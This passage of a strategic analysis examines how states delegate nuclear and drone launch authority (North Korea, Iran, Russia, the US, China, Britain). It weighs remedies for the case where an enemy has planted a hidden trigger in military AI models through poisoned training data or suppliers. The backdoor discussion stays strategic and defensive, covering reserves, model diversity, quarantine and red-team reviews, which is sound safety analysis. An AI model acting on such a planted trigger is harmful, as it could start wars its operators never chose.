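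North Korea's law sets a looser condition for this strike than the Cold War rules did. Eisenhower's commanders could fire only if there was no time to get a decision from the president, and the crew of the Soviet Perimeter system had to confirm nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. North Korea's law requires only that an attack has put the command system "in danger". Read literally, it calls for a strike even if Kim is still alive and able to forbid it, and it doesn't specify who judges whether the danger is real.

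Analysts disagree about what "automatically" means. APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, by a South Korean defence researcher, compares the clause to Perimeter but says that reading any delegation of authority into it goes too far. It expects North Korea to try to build such a system in the long term, which suggests that the law described an ambition. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) assumes that the law already passed launch authority down to others if the leadership was hit. The comparison with Perimeter doesn't settle whether "automatically" means launch without a human decision, because on Podvig's account people at a reserve post would have made the final decision in that system. The word may refer to a machine or to officers required to carry out a sealed plan without hesitation.

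The law also allows preemption. North Korea may use nuclear weapons if it judges that a "fatal military attack" on its important strategic sites is coming, or to take the initiative in a war. Davenport doubts that a law from a largely symbolic legislature would restrain Kim if he wanted a different policy. By the same reasoning, the law would not oblige him to carry out the automatic strike. Its text is better evidence of what he wants his enemies to expect than of what his officers would do.

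### The constitution of 2026

Article 89 of North Korea's revised constitution gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim's state office. The chairman "may also delegate" the power to use them to a state organisation for nuclear command, according to the translation in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026). The article doesn't mention an automatic strike or an attack on the leadership.

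Fox News nevertheless quoted the "automatically and immediately" sentence from the 2022 law as the "updated provision", and IntelliNews' *North Korea changes constitution to trigger nuclear strike* also conflated the law with the constitution in its headline. The error matters because under the law a strike "shall" follow, whereas under the constitution Kim only "may" delegate. Even the Institute for the Study of War writes at one point that the chairman "should" delegate, although its own side-by-side translation has "may".

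North Korea's parliament adopted the revision in March 2026, according to Cha and Han (2026) in *Implication of North Korea's New Constitution*. South Korea's unification ministry released the text in May, so references to the "May amendments" use the date of disclosure. *N. Korea dials down hostility toward Seoul in revised constitution* (The Korea Times, 2026) dates the release to Tuesday 5 May, while *North Korea's new constitution deepens split with Seoul* (Huh, 2026) gives 6 May. According to 38 North, the document probably combines changes from several sessions since 2021. The delegation sentence is not in the 2023 constitution, so it was added between then and March 2026.

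This makes it hard to say whether the sentence was a response to the war in Iran. American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader on 28 February, a few weeks before Kim addressed the parliament. The timing suggests a link, but the 2022 law shows that Kim was already worried about decapitation more than three years earlier.

Analysts also disagree about how much the sentence changed. The Institute for the Study of War calls it North Korea's first mention of nuclear delegation. 38 North says it very probably just publicises plans that have existed for years, and reads it as covering only a counterstrike, although the translated sentence has no such limit. Cha and Han treat it as an extension of the 2022 law and of a "nuclear trigger" system introduced in 2023. Huh describes Kim's authority as exclusive and doesn't mention delegation. Exclusive authority doesn't quite contradict delegation,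 since Kim alone decides whether to share it, but Huh's account would mislead readers about what might happen in a war.

North Korea's motive for delegating launch authority is easier to see. South Korea has published plans, known as Kill Chain and Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, for precision strikes on the North's missile launchers and leaders. North Korea has been spreading its weapons across mobile launchers, which are harder to destroy but may lose contact with Kim Jong Un. Suppose an attacker thinks it has an 80 percent chance of killing Kim before he can give an order. If nobody else can launch, it has an 80 percent chance of avoiding retaliation. If Kim has delegated authority to an organisation, and the attacker has only a 50 percent chance of also stopping that organisation from ordering a launch, the figure falls to 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5). Delegation therefore makes the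 attack much less attractive, even if Kim never intends to use a nuclear weapon first.

That benefit would disappear if Kim's headquarters and the organisation authenticated orders with the same AI model, since one hidden trigger could silence both.

South Korean AI could add to the pressure on Kim to delegate launch authority. 38 North's *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (2026) estimates that the North has 60 to 100 nuclear weapons, and urges South Korea to build an AI-driven "kill web" that would find mobile launchers and fire on them almost immediately. If it worked, Kim would have less time to delegate in a crisis and more reason to do it beforehand. The Institute for the Study of War says his willingness to delegate in practice is unclear. He has spent years concentrating power in his own office, and may well prefer not to delegate even though he is permitted to.

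### Iran's isolated units

Iran is a wartime example of delegated command, though with conventional missiles and drones. The opening strikes of 28 February killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the head of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that controls Iran's ballistic missiles. Reuters reported in the first week of the war that the Guards had expected to lose their leaders and had delegated authority far down the ranks before the attack. Iran kept firing at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states.

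Iranian officials gave differing accounts at the time. On 1 March the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera that units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions given in advance, as quoted in RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*. This plainly describes pre-delegation. Two days later the deputy defence minister said on television that every commander had named successors three ranks deep. This is a succession plan, which replaces a dead commander without giving the successor any new discretion.

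The distinction mattered when Iranian weapons hit countries that Tehran said it had not meant to attack. Drones struck the Omani port of Duqm on 1 March and injured a foreign worker. Araghchi said the attacks on Oman were "not our choice", according to The Jerusalem Post. On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to Iran's neighbours and said the forces had been "leaderless and had to act independently", according to a translation in MIA's *Iranian president apologizes for strikes on neighbouring countries* (2026).

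Associated Press' *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026) reports that missiles and drones were flying toward the Gulf states as Pezeshkian spoke, and that the armed forces' spokesman then said Iran had hit only countries that gave America space for its attack. The next day, according to *Iranian president says remarks misinterpreted as Gulf strikes continue*, Pezeshkian said the enemy had "misinterpreted" his remarks. Within eight days, Iranian officials had blamed isolated units, defended the strikes and partly withdrawn the apology.

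A government in this position has good reason to blame its junior officers, because if it says its units were out of contact, it can attack a neighbour and apologise in the same week. Hilotin, in *Iran's war doctrine revealed*, reads Araghchi's references to "decentralised mosaic defence", the Guards' name for the doctrine, as "strategic theatre" as much as strategy, meant to convince enemies that killing leaders would achieve nothing. The official statements are therefore reasonably good evidence that Iran had standing instructions, but rather poor evidence about who chose any particular target.

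Iran's "mosaic defense" doctrine dates from 2005, when the Guards announced a reorganisation into 31 commands after watching American forces quickly topple centralised regimes (The Soufan Center's *Iran's 'Mosaic Defense' Strategy* (2026)). Outside analysts concentrated on the danger of error. Reuters warned that the doctrine, which empowers mid-ranking officers to attack neighbouring states, could lead to miscalculation or a wider war. RFE/RL cites experts who feared uncoordinated strikes and navigation errors. Turkey, a NATO member, intercepted an Iranian missile on 4 March, and Azerbaijan accused Iran of a drone attack on an airport the next day. The head of Iran's armed forces denied both attacks in unusually direct terms.

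Simple arithmetic supports the worry. If each of 31 commands had a 1 percent chance in any week of attacking something its government did not want attacked, and their mistakes were unrelated, there would be a 27 percent chance of at least one such attack in the first week and a 71 percent chance within four weeks. Commands that all took their targets from one AI model could make the same mistake at the same time, just as drones that share a vision model could.

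Later reporting weakens the case that mid-ranking officers were to blame. Opposition media cited by the Institute for the Study of War reported that in April Pezeshkian accused two of the most senior commanders of "unilaterally" escalating the strikes on the Gulf. Reuters' *Iran's Guards Seize Wartime Power, Blunting Supreme Leader's Role* (2026) described a country with no single undisputed arbiter at the top. If the men who ran the war wanted to hit the Gulf states, the strikes were policy, and delegation explains them less than Araghchi suggested.

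Delegation seems to have kept Iran fighting in the 2026 war. Small Wars Journal's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026) compares that war with the one in June 2025, when Israel also killed senior commanders at the start. In 2025 Iran's salvos became less coordinated as the war went on, although Iran had had the same doctrine for two decades. The article attributes the difference to surprise. The 2025 attack left command posts vacant, whereas in 2026 an American build-up gave Tehran time to prepare. The comparison is loose, because the destruction of launchers may explain part of the decline in 2025. Still, it suggests that a leader who first thinks of delegating several days into a standoff may be too late to do it well.

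Iran has since partly recentralised its command. In August 2026 the new supreme leader ordered the merger of its two top military headquarters, which the Institute for the Study of War assessed was probably meant to speed up wartime decisions and coordination. None of this was early use in the sense of firing before an attack landed, because the war had already begun. The units also knew that the bombing had isolated them, and they had no particular reason to suspect that their own missiles were compromised.

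### Russia, the United States and China

Russia's published conditions for using nuclear weapons come closer to covering sabotage. The version of *Basic Principles of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence* that Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024 lists several circumstances in which Russia might use them. One is reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way, which would allow launch on warning. Another is enemy action against critical government or military sites, if disabling them would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. The 2020 version contained the same condition.

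The Russian wording doesn't require a bombing, so a cyber attack that cut off a command post's communications could qualify, and perhaps so could a trigger that kept an AI model in the warning system from detecting an attack. But the document describes when nuclear use becomes possible and leaves the decision to the president. North Korea's law, by contrast, uses "shall", as if there were no choice. The Russian condition also covers only the systems that a nuclear response depends on, so it wouldn't apply to a fleet of coastal drones.

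American policy has contained a similar warning. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, said the United States might consider nuclear use after a significant non-nuclear strategic attack, such as one on its nuclear forces, their command and control, or its warning systems. The 2022 review omitted those examples and referred more generally to extreme circumstances. It also said that the United States could launch while under attack but did not rely on doing so, because its forces could withstand a first strike. This position is closer to a policy of absorbing an attack before retaliating than anything in the North Korean or Russian texts, and it depends on submarines that an enemy can't find.

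Neither review says how Washington would respond to an intrusion it found before anyone used it. The vagueness may be deliberate, since an intruder could learn from a precise rule how far it could safely go. But the vagueness also means that an intruder that only wants to read messages can't be sure whether it has done enough to provoke a response.

China's stated policy since its first nuclear test in 1964 has been never to use nuclear weapons first. But the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military say that China is building what Chinese writers call an "early warning counterstrike", a form of launch on warning. The 2025 report estimated that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields. It also said that Chinese satellites could reportedly detect a launch within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre within three or four minutes.

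These assessments of China's launch posture come mostly from a rival. Satellites and loaded silos make launch on warning possible, but they do not prove that Chinese leaders would choose it. China considers such a launch compatible with its no-first-use promise because the enemy would already have fired. If the warning were false, however, China would have used nuclear weapons first by mistake. If China came to distrust the software that interprets its sensors, it might go back to waiting for an attack to land before retaliating, or it might delegate launch authority to its silo commanders, although no public evidence suggests that it plans to delegate.

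### Pledges of human control

Some of the same governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

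The talks between Donald Trump and Xi in November 2026 produced a broader and less definite result. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". China therefore put a general principle in writing, but the specific commitment about military decisions rests on Bessent's statement.

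These differences in wording matter for a state that suspects its AI is compromised. A promise about the final decision would not stop a corrupted model from showing the president an attack that isn't happening. The American formula is better because it also covers the actions that inform the decision, though a person who glances at a screen before passing on a warning might satisfy it. None of the nuclear pledges covers drones, while Bessent's version would, though it is unclear whether it binds anyone.

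Human control also allows pre-delegation. If Kim gave launch authority to his nuclear command organisation, people would still make the decision, but they would be different people with less information. The pledges rule out a machine that fires by itself, but a government that suspects its AI is compromised already has more reason to avoid that than any other form of early use.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. They cite the Soviet "dead hand", Perimeter, as a precedent for automating launch decisions and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The precedent is less clear than they suggest, because Perimeter seems to have left much to its human crew. Their point about weaker states is more persuasive. North Korea is the weaker side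 in its standoff, and its law says a nuclear strike will be launched "automatically" if an attack endangers its command system.

### What counts as an attack on command

None of these texts appears to cover an AI model that an enemy may have corrupted in advance. Governments may have secret plans for this case, as Eisenhower had secret instructions, but the public conditions were written for missiles, bombs and the deaths of leaders.

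If the leader in the strait had a doctrine like Russia's, an intelligence report about the coastal drones would meet none of its conditions. If the suspect software instead sorted radar tracks for the nuclear warning system, using the trigger would probably count as disrupting a nuclear response, but it is unclear whether planting it would. Under North Korea's law, a planted trigger might already have put the command system "in danger", but lawyers could dispute whether it was "an attack by hostile forces". Whoever planted the trigger may think of it as espionage or insurance and expect no response.

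A state may also enter a confrontation without realising that a secret cyber attack has already compromised it, as Rendall and colleagues point out. Doctrine does not cover this case, because every condition in it depends on someone noticing that something is wrong.

A decapitation strike is fairly easy to notice. Headquarters is destroyed, communications stop, and a provincial commander opens the standing orders. A command system compromised by an enemy, however, might keep sending that commander correctly formatted messages with valid codes, falsely reporting that all is well or that the capital has been destroyed. Orders that take effect when contact is lost would do nothing in the first case. In the second, they could start the war the enemy wanted even though every officer involved had followed doctrine.

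## Postures and doctrines that reduce the pressure

Most measures that could help the leader in the strait have to be in place before the standoff begins. In peacetime, a state can keep part of its force free of the suspect models, limit how many units a single fault can affect, and decide what its commanders will do if they suspect sabotage. All of these measures have drawbacks, and some versions would make early use more likely.

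### A force the trigger cannot reach

A trusted reserve in the strait might consist of crewed patrol boats, sea mines and missile batteries with older guidance, none of which shares a model, software or a supplier with the drones. With such a reserve, the leader can hold the drones back tonight without risking having no usable forces tomorrow.

In the decision model, the owner lost 100 if the rival attacked while its force was disabled, and 100 if it struck first and its force failed. Suppose a large reserve lowers the loss from an attack on a disabled force to 84 and the loss from a failed first strike to 64. A compromise then adds only 4 to either loss:

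expected cost of striking now = 60 + 4 × q × (1 − s)

expected cost of being struck = 80 + 4 × q

With the reserve, an owner with a 50 percent suspicion (q = 0.5) has a critical risk of 60 ÷ 82, or 73 percent, if a compromised force would still work today, and 62 ÷ 82, or 76 percent, if it would fail. Without the reserve, these figures were 67 and 89 percent. An owner with no suspicion has a critical risk of 75 percent, so suspicion barely affects the decision when there is a reserve. A smaller reserve that removes only half of the extra loss would keep the critical risk between 71 and 82 percent.

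The effect on bargaining is larger. An owner that expects to concede 40 if its force is compromised has a critical risk of 57 percent. If the reserve lets it resist most of those demands and concede only 8, the critical risk rises to 72 percent.

But a reserve can also remove a reason for caution. An owner that expects its drones to fail today should be slow to strike, but the reserve lowers its critical risk from 89 to 76 percent. Ellsberg preferred weapons that are hard to destroy but add little to a first strike, and these could avoid the problem. If mines and coastal batteries lower the loss from being attacked to 84 but don't help after a failed first strike, the critical risk lies between 73 and 98 percent, depending on whether the drones would work.

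American advisers have mostly proposed a different kind of reserve. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, urged it to segment its forces so that key elements could survive a comprehensive cyber attack, according to AFCEA's *U.S. Defense Science Board Calls for Segmented Force Cyber Defense*. The board's *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence* (2017) developed this into a "thin line" of forces able to retaliate after an all-out cyber attack. The board thought the Pentagon could not protect everything against Russia or China and should concentrate on offensive cyber forces, nuclear forces, submarines with Tomahawk cruise missiles, and heavy bombers, along with the communications and electricity they need.

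The Defense Science Board feared that American weapons might fail to fire or be turned against American troops. It also warned that if non-nuclear forces were not resilient, a president could face "an unnecessarily early decision of nuclear use". That is a strong argument for a reserve that can retaliate without nuclear weapons. However, such a reserve, for example a submarine full of cruise missiles, is also useful for striking first, so it may not reassure a rival.

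It is also hard to be sure that the reserve is separate. *Hacking UK Trident*, by the security think tank BASIC, warns that a successful cyber attack could neutralise the operations of Britain's missile submarines, which look like an ideal reserve. Weapons with no AI can have hidden triggers too. Kier, Rand and Thies (2022), in *“Hacking” Away at Risks at the Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, cite a 2013 Defense Science Board description of how a state could plant faulty hardware that gives wrong results "for specified inputs". But the reserve does not have to be perfect to help. If there is an even chance that a compromise of the drones extends to the reserve, the critical risk for a force that works today is 70 percent, above the 67 percent without a reserve.

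Defence ministries may underfund a reserve of older forces because it looks wasteful on average. Suppose a state spends a quarter of its budget on older forces that deliver half as much strength for the money as drones. If nothing is wrong, it has 87.5 units of strength, compared with 100 with drones alone. If there is a 7 percent chance that a trigger disables every drone, its average strength is about 82, compared with 93 with drones alone. The reserve raises average strength only if the chance of compromise exceeds 50 percent. But a leader in a crisis worries about the worst case, in which the reserve leaves the state with 12.5 units instead of none.

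A reserve also reduces the pressure on the planter to fire, because the planter has less to lose when its trigger expires. In the earlier example, an audit lowered the planter's threshold for firing to 59 percent. Suppose the reserve raises the planter's loss from starting a war from 40 to 65, and its loss from a later war with a working trigger from 50 to 70. Its threshold during the audit then rises to about 86 percent. To get this benefit, the owner has to let the rival know that the reserve exists, though not exactly how it works.

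### Limits on what one fault can reach

A state that cannot afford a reserve can at least avoid running every drone on the same model. A fleet of 1,000 drones running one suspect model has a 7 percent chance of failing all at once. If the owner divides the fleet among four unrelated models, each with its own 7 percent risk, the chance of losing every drone falls to about 1 in 40,000, but the chance that at least one model is compromised rises to 25 percent.

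That is a good trade if the owner fears its forces will be disabled, because 750 drones can probably still defend the coast. It is a worse one if the owner fears they will be misdirected, since 250 drones attacking the wrong ships could be enough to start a war. Variety makes a state's weapons more likely to work when needed, but it also creates more ways for them to fire when they shouldn't.

The four models may also be less independent than they look, because suppliers that train on the same public data could all take in the same poisoned material. If half of the 7 percent risk came from a shared source, the chance of losing all 1,000 drones would be about 3.5 percent. Buying from four companies therefore achieves little unless the state also checks where each company gets its data, base model and coding tools.

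Headquarters have a similar problem, which Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) call "algorithmic monoculture" in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. If every staff relies on the same models, the armed forces lose the variety of judgement that might let somebody notice what the models miss.

Torges proposes that AI forces adopt three kinds of safeguard that nuclear states have developed. Integrity of command ensures that units act only on genuine orders, for example by authenticating them cryptographically. Containment limits how much of the force any one command post can reach and avoids vulnerabilities shared by all units. Soundness of command is a check on the orders themselves, such as requiring more than one party to agree before the force acts or allowing units to refuse an order on narrow grounds such as illegality.

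Integrity of command offers little protection against a pattern painted on a ship's deck that makes a drone misbehave, because the drone can misbehave even when its orders are genuine. Containment deals with that danger more directly. But neither safeguard would stop a frightened leader from ordering a preemptive strike, since the order would be genuine and the forces might be working perfectly. Only soundness of command addresses that risk, and Torges expects commanders to resist it because it constrains them, whereas the other safeguards protect their control.

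Requiring a second person's consent also has a military drawback, because an enemy could block retaliation by killing or isolating either person. A state could limit that risk by requiring consent only for firing first, so that retaliation would be no harder to order than before.

How a state lays out its command network also affects the risk. Schneider uses network theory to predict which kind of nuclear use each layout makes most likely:

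| | A few large hubs with few links | Many small nodes with many links |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional networks entangled | Inadvertent use | Accidental use |
| Nuclear and conventional networks separate | Deliberate use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

The reasoning depends on how certain an attacker can be. If the nuclear network is separate and relies on a few hubs, an attacker knows what it is hitting and can expect the damage to last, which makes a deliberate first strike more attractive. If a hub also serves conventional forces, an attacker may hit it during an ordinary battle and cripple nuclear warning without meaning to. Many small nodes make any single attack less damaging, but when conventional forces share them, the complexity raises the risk of an accident. These hypotheses cannot be tested against past cases, because no state has used nuclear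 weapons while under cyber attack.

A state that separates nuclear command from its drones' software also needs to spread out the separate network. Separation keeps doubts about the drones from extending to the nuclear force, but on its own it gives a planter a clearer target. Britain seems to have tried to do both. *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019) describes a nuclear command system with multiple paths and frequencies, fall-back systems and its own encryption.

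For states that cannot afford so much duplication, Schneider suggests hardening the hubs against attack, but calls this a risky bet because a state can't easily prove that its defenders will succeed. The bet is worse for AI models, since an owner cannot prove that a model has no trigger. A second, different model is therefore probably a better use of money than more tests of the first.

Schneider also recommends that nuclear states consider manual operations, so that a damaged system fails gradually rather than all at once. People could sort radar tracks without AI, though more slowly, but they could not fly a large drone fleet. If each operator can steer one drone, 50 trained operators would keep 5 percent of a 1,000-drone fleet in use, and only while jamming did not break the control links. Crews also have to practise without the software, which means giving up some of its speed in exercises.

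### Deciding after the attack

A ride-out posture removes the need to decide within minutes, but a leader may fear dying before giving the order to retaliate. *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) proposes a compromise called "decide under attack". Winnefeld was vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and also led NORAD, the command that handled the American false alarms.

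Under Winnefeld's proposal, a president who receives an uncertain warning would order a response to begin a few hours later, using submarine missiles, bombers already in the air and any surviving land-based missiles. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, but the response would go ahead if the attack was real and killed the president. Winnefeld wants to avoid both an irrevocable launch on a false alarm and a failure to answer a real attack because the president is unsure. A president certain of an attack could still launch at once.

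The delayed order would help an owner that distrusts its weapons but trusts its command. In the earlier example, such an owner would fire on a single warning if its suspicion were 50 percent. If a delayed order made retaliation more certain and reduced the owner's loss if struck from 90 to 82, its threshold for firing would rise from 67 to 73 percent. The owner would then wait, because the warning is only 71 percent credible.

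Winnefeld acknowledges one remaining danger, which is that a false warning could lead the president to give the delayed order, and the president or the whole command system could then be lost before anyone cancelled it. Winnefeld considers this extremely unlikely, which is fair if the failures are unrelated. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a serious false warning in a year, a 50 percent chance that the president responds with a delayed order, and a 0.1 percent chance of losing the ability to cancel. The annual risk is 1 in 200,000. But if a fault in shared AI software could cause both the false warning and the loss of contact, the chance of being unable to cancel might be 10 percent, which would raise the annual risk to 1 in 2,000. The cancellation link therefore needs to be at least as independent of the suspect software as the weapons are.

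Kier and colleagues recommend that Russia and the United States both adopt the idea, because cyber vulnerabilities create new sources of false alarms and make leaders more inclined to believe them. In their version, the response could wait until warheads have exploded. They accept that the country would lose some missiles in their silos, but think a lower chance of war is worth that loss. The loss would be significant for the United States, which had 45 percent of its deployed warheads on silo-based missiles when they wrote. Russia has more of its force on mobile launchers. Either country could make the change without the other's agreement.

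The proposal is harder to apply to drones. A submarine can survive the first day of a war and fire later, but drones parked on an airfield may be destroyed before they can be used. Storing a delayed attack order in a drone that the rival might take over would also be reckless. So in practice, a ride-out posture for AI forces depends on a separate, trusted reserve that can survive the attack.

### Orders for a silent capital

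Britain has a plan for retaliation that doesn't depend on warning. Each prime minister writes four identical letters, one for each of the country's nuclear-armed submarines. According to Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026), a crew would open its letter only if it determined that Britain had been attacked and that no orders were coming.

Forces News lists the instructions a letter is thought to contain: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or put the submarine under American or Australian command if possible. The list is unofficial, and Pashby (2026) reports in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains* that the Ministry of Defence replied in July that it held no documents showing what the options were. An enemy therefore cannot know whether the submarines would retaliate, and cannot count on destroying London to prevent it.

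As delegation, the letters have two advantages over North Korea's law. They apply only after an attack has happened, while the law applies when an attack merely endangers the command system, and they are kept on submarines that can wait for better information. A prime minister who trusts this arrangement does not need to launch early for fear of dying. The drawback is that a crew able to act without London must have everything required to fire, which is the weakness Feaver and Geers identified in American delegation.

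For nuclear forces, a government could require both confirmed nuclear explosions and loss of contact before any delegated authority takes effect, as the Soviet system Perimeter reportedly did. Jamming or a faulty radio could break contact on perhaps one day in ten during a crisis. If sensors wrongly confirmed an explosion on one day in 1,000, and the two errors were unrelated, both would occur on only one day in 10,000. This protection disappears if one AI model judges both conditions, because a single fault could then cause both errors.

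No signal in a drone war is as hard to fake as a nuclear explosion. The nearest equivalent might be a missile strike on headquarters confirmed by eyewitnesses, together with several hours of silence on links that do not use the suspect software. Waiting for both would take too long for a unit facing an immediate attack, so local commanders would still need ordinary rules of self-defence. Those rules could let a unit shoot at whatever is attacking it but not start a campaign against the rival's ports.

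### Quarantine first

A government could also decide in advance that suspected compromise leads to quarantine and repair, and never by itself to a higher alert, delegated authority or a strike. Engineers would first scan a stored copy of the suspect model. Commanders would then move important tasks to other forces, take the suspect units off the network and lock their weapons. The units would return to service with a replacement model that engineers had already tested.

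This doctrine would formalize what most owners did when they found an enemy inside their systems in peacetime. It would also give officials an alternative to asking for authority to fire. A leader could still order a strike, but would have to justify it with other evidence that an attack was coming.

A rival could exploit the rule by faking a reason for suspicion. If a plausible intelligence report is enough to ground every drone, the rival can disarm the owner without compromising any of them. A good rule therefore needs a standard of evidence and a limit on how many units can be out of action at once. If a repair takes a week, the owner can repair the whole fleet together and have no drones that week, or repair a quarter at a time over four weeks and keep at least three-quarters in service. The slower method suits an owner that fears its drones will be disabled, since a suspect drone may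 still be better than none. If the drones might be turned against it, the owner may have to lock up the whole fleet at once.

Standing down a force can show a rival that the state is weak. In the decision model, an owner that feared its forces might be turned could accept a rise in the chance of attack from 50 to 55 percent in order to stand them down. Suppose the chance of attack rises to 65 percent if the rival notices and stays at 50 percent if it does not. The owner should stand down if there is a one in four chance that the rival notices, which makes the average chance of attack about 54 percent, but not if there is an even chance, which makes it 57.5 percent.

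The best way to hide a stand-down is probably to take drones out of service routinely. If a fifth of the fleet is always in its hangars for software replacement, the rival learns little from seeing drones return. The owner can keep patrols running with crewed boats and leave locked drones visible on the airfield. It could also offer a mutual pullback from the strait, presenting a withdrawal it needed anyway as a concession. These measures may fail if whoever planted the compromise knows what the trigger does and guesses why the patrols have changed. They also become dangerous if the replacement forces appear to be preparing to attack, which is another reason to prefer a defensive reserve.

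### Reviews before a crisis

The safest time to look for triggers is when nobody expects a war. In the earlier example, a planter would fire during an audit only if it thought war was at least 59 percent likely. In a quiet year it might put the chance at 1 or 2 percent, so it would have no good reason to fire during the same audit.

Nuclear states can use fail-safe reviews for this. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, defines these in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks on whether nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. It warns that AI undermines three assumptions behind past reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement stays central, and that testing can adequately validate the technology.

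A review that looked only at launch systems would miss much of the problem. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many other sensors and networks feed into them. A small error in one AI model could grow as other models build on its output, and leaders might not know that AI shaped what they read. Shanahan, a retired air force general, wants detailed studies and red teaming, in which a friendly team plays the attacker, because leaders may not have time in a crisis to ask how AI influenced a recommendation. He also wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

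The Defense Science Board recommended that the red team be independent of whoever runs the system under test, and that it consider suppliers and insiders as well as hackers. The board modelled the team on the programme that has spent decades looking for ways an enemy might find American missile submarines. For AI forces, such a team could search for triggers, map which units share a model, and test how quickly a planted trigger would take effect once fighting began. In the decision model, that timing determines whether suspicion strengthens the case for striking or for waiting, and an intelligence service may be unable to discover it during a standoff.

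Reviews also carry two risks. The list of weaknesses they produce is a target for spies, and their findings may add to the fear that drives early use. A government can reduce the second risk by pairing each serious finding with a repair and a deadline.

### The case for automatic retaliation

Some strategists would rather make it pointless to trigger a compromise than persuade the state that owns the AI to be patient. If retaliation will follow no matter how well the attacker disables the leadership or the forces, the attacker gains little by triggering the compromise. Adam Lowther, a defence analyst quoted in Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, argues that the United States may need an automated, AI-based response system to keep its nuclear deterrent credible. Only a minority of experts discuss this seriously, but some teams in the wargame had the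 same idea, and the surveys by Schwartz and Horowitz give it partial support.

For conventional weapons in a short crisis, there is a serious argument for automatic retaliation, because it could deter the planter from attacking. Suppose it raises the planter's loss to 75 in any war in which the trigger works, compared with 80 in a war without the trigger. The planter's threshold for firing during an audit then rises from 59 to 96 percent. If this cut the owner's estimate of the chance of attack from 31 to 10 percent, the owner's expected loss would fall from 28 to 9. Given a loss of 80 from an accidental war, the owner would gain as long as the system had less than about a 24 percent chance of starting one.

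The argument is much weaker for nuclear weapons. If the harm from an accidental launch were set at 1,000, the acceptable chance of one would fall below 2 percent. The system would probably also stay on for years, and at an accident rate of half a percent a year, the chance of at least one accident over 20 years is about 10 percent. The owner could keep it off except in a crisis, but the rival might see switching it on as preparation for war.

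The planter could also put a trigger in the automatic system, so that system would have to use models, software and suppliers separate from those of the suspect force. Building it would therefore mean building a trusted reserve and then putting it under automatic control. In the example above, a reserve under human control already raised the planter's threshold to 86 percent. Automating the reserve would raise the threshold by another ten points, but it would also create a new way for a war to start by accident.

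"Decide under attack" keeps some of the same deterrent effect, because the response still goes ahead if the president dies. Winnefeld stresses that enemies should know about the option, and contrasts it with Russia's "Dead Hand" because a president has to order the response. That seems better for a nuclear state worried about losing its leaders than a machine that needs no order.

### What each remedy requires

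A government should begin with cheap measures that need no one else's consent, since it can start them at once. The table ranks the remedies roughly by how cheaply and independently a government can adopt them, and shows which ones a leader could still use several days into a standoff.

| Remedy | What it mainly needs | Possible during a standoff? |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine rule | A decision by the state alone | Yes, if replacements are ready |
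| Strict conditions for delegated authority | A decision by the state alone | Yes |
| Fail-safe review | Some money and access to secret systems | Only a quick scan |
| Different models and extra command nodes | Much more money | Hardly |
| Manual fallback | Lost speed, trained operators | Only with crews that have practised |
| Ride-out or decide under attack | Possible loss of vulnerable weapons | Partly, if other forces would survive |
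| Trusted reserve | Money and lost capability | Only with older forces still in service |
| Agreed limits on sabotage | A rival's cooperation | Unlikely |

This section lists the remedies by what they require, not by how much they help. A trusted reserve is near the bottom because it is expensive, but it does the most to keep suspicion from changing the decision. Several of the cheaper remedies also work poorly without it. For instance, a quarantine rule is much easier to follow when other forces can guard the coast. The cheapest way to get a reserve may be to delay scrapping older equipment when the drones arrive.

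Agreements come last because they depend on the state that may have planted the trigger. Kier and colleagues suggest that the five main nuclear powers jointly acknowledge the risk and promise that only a head of state or government can order a cyber attack on another's nuclear command systems, including those that also serve conventional forces. They do not propose a complete ban, because a state certain of an imminent nuclear attack is unlikely to give up a chance to stop it. A similar promise about hidden triggers could make an intelligence agency less likely to use one on its own initiative. But nobody could verify the promise, and it would not remove the triggers.

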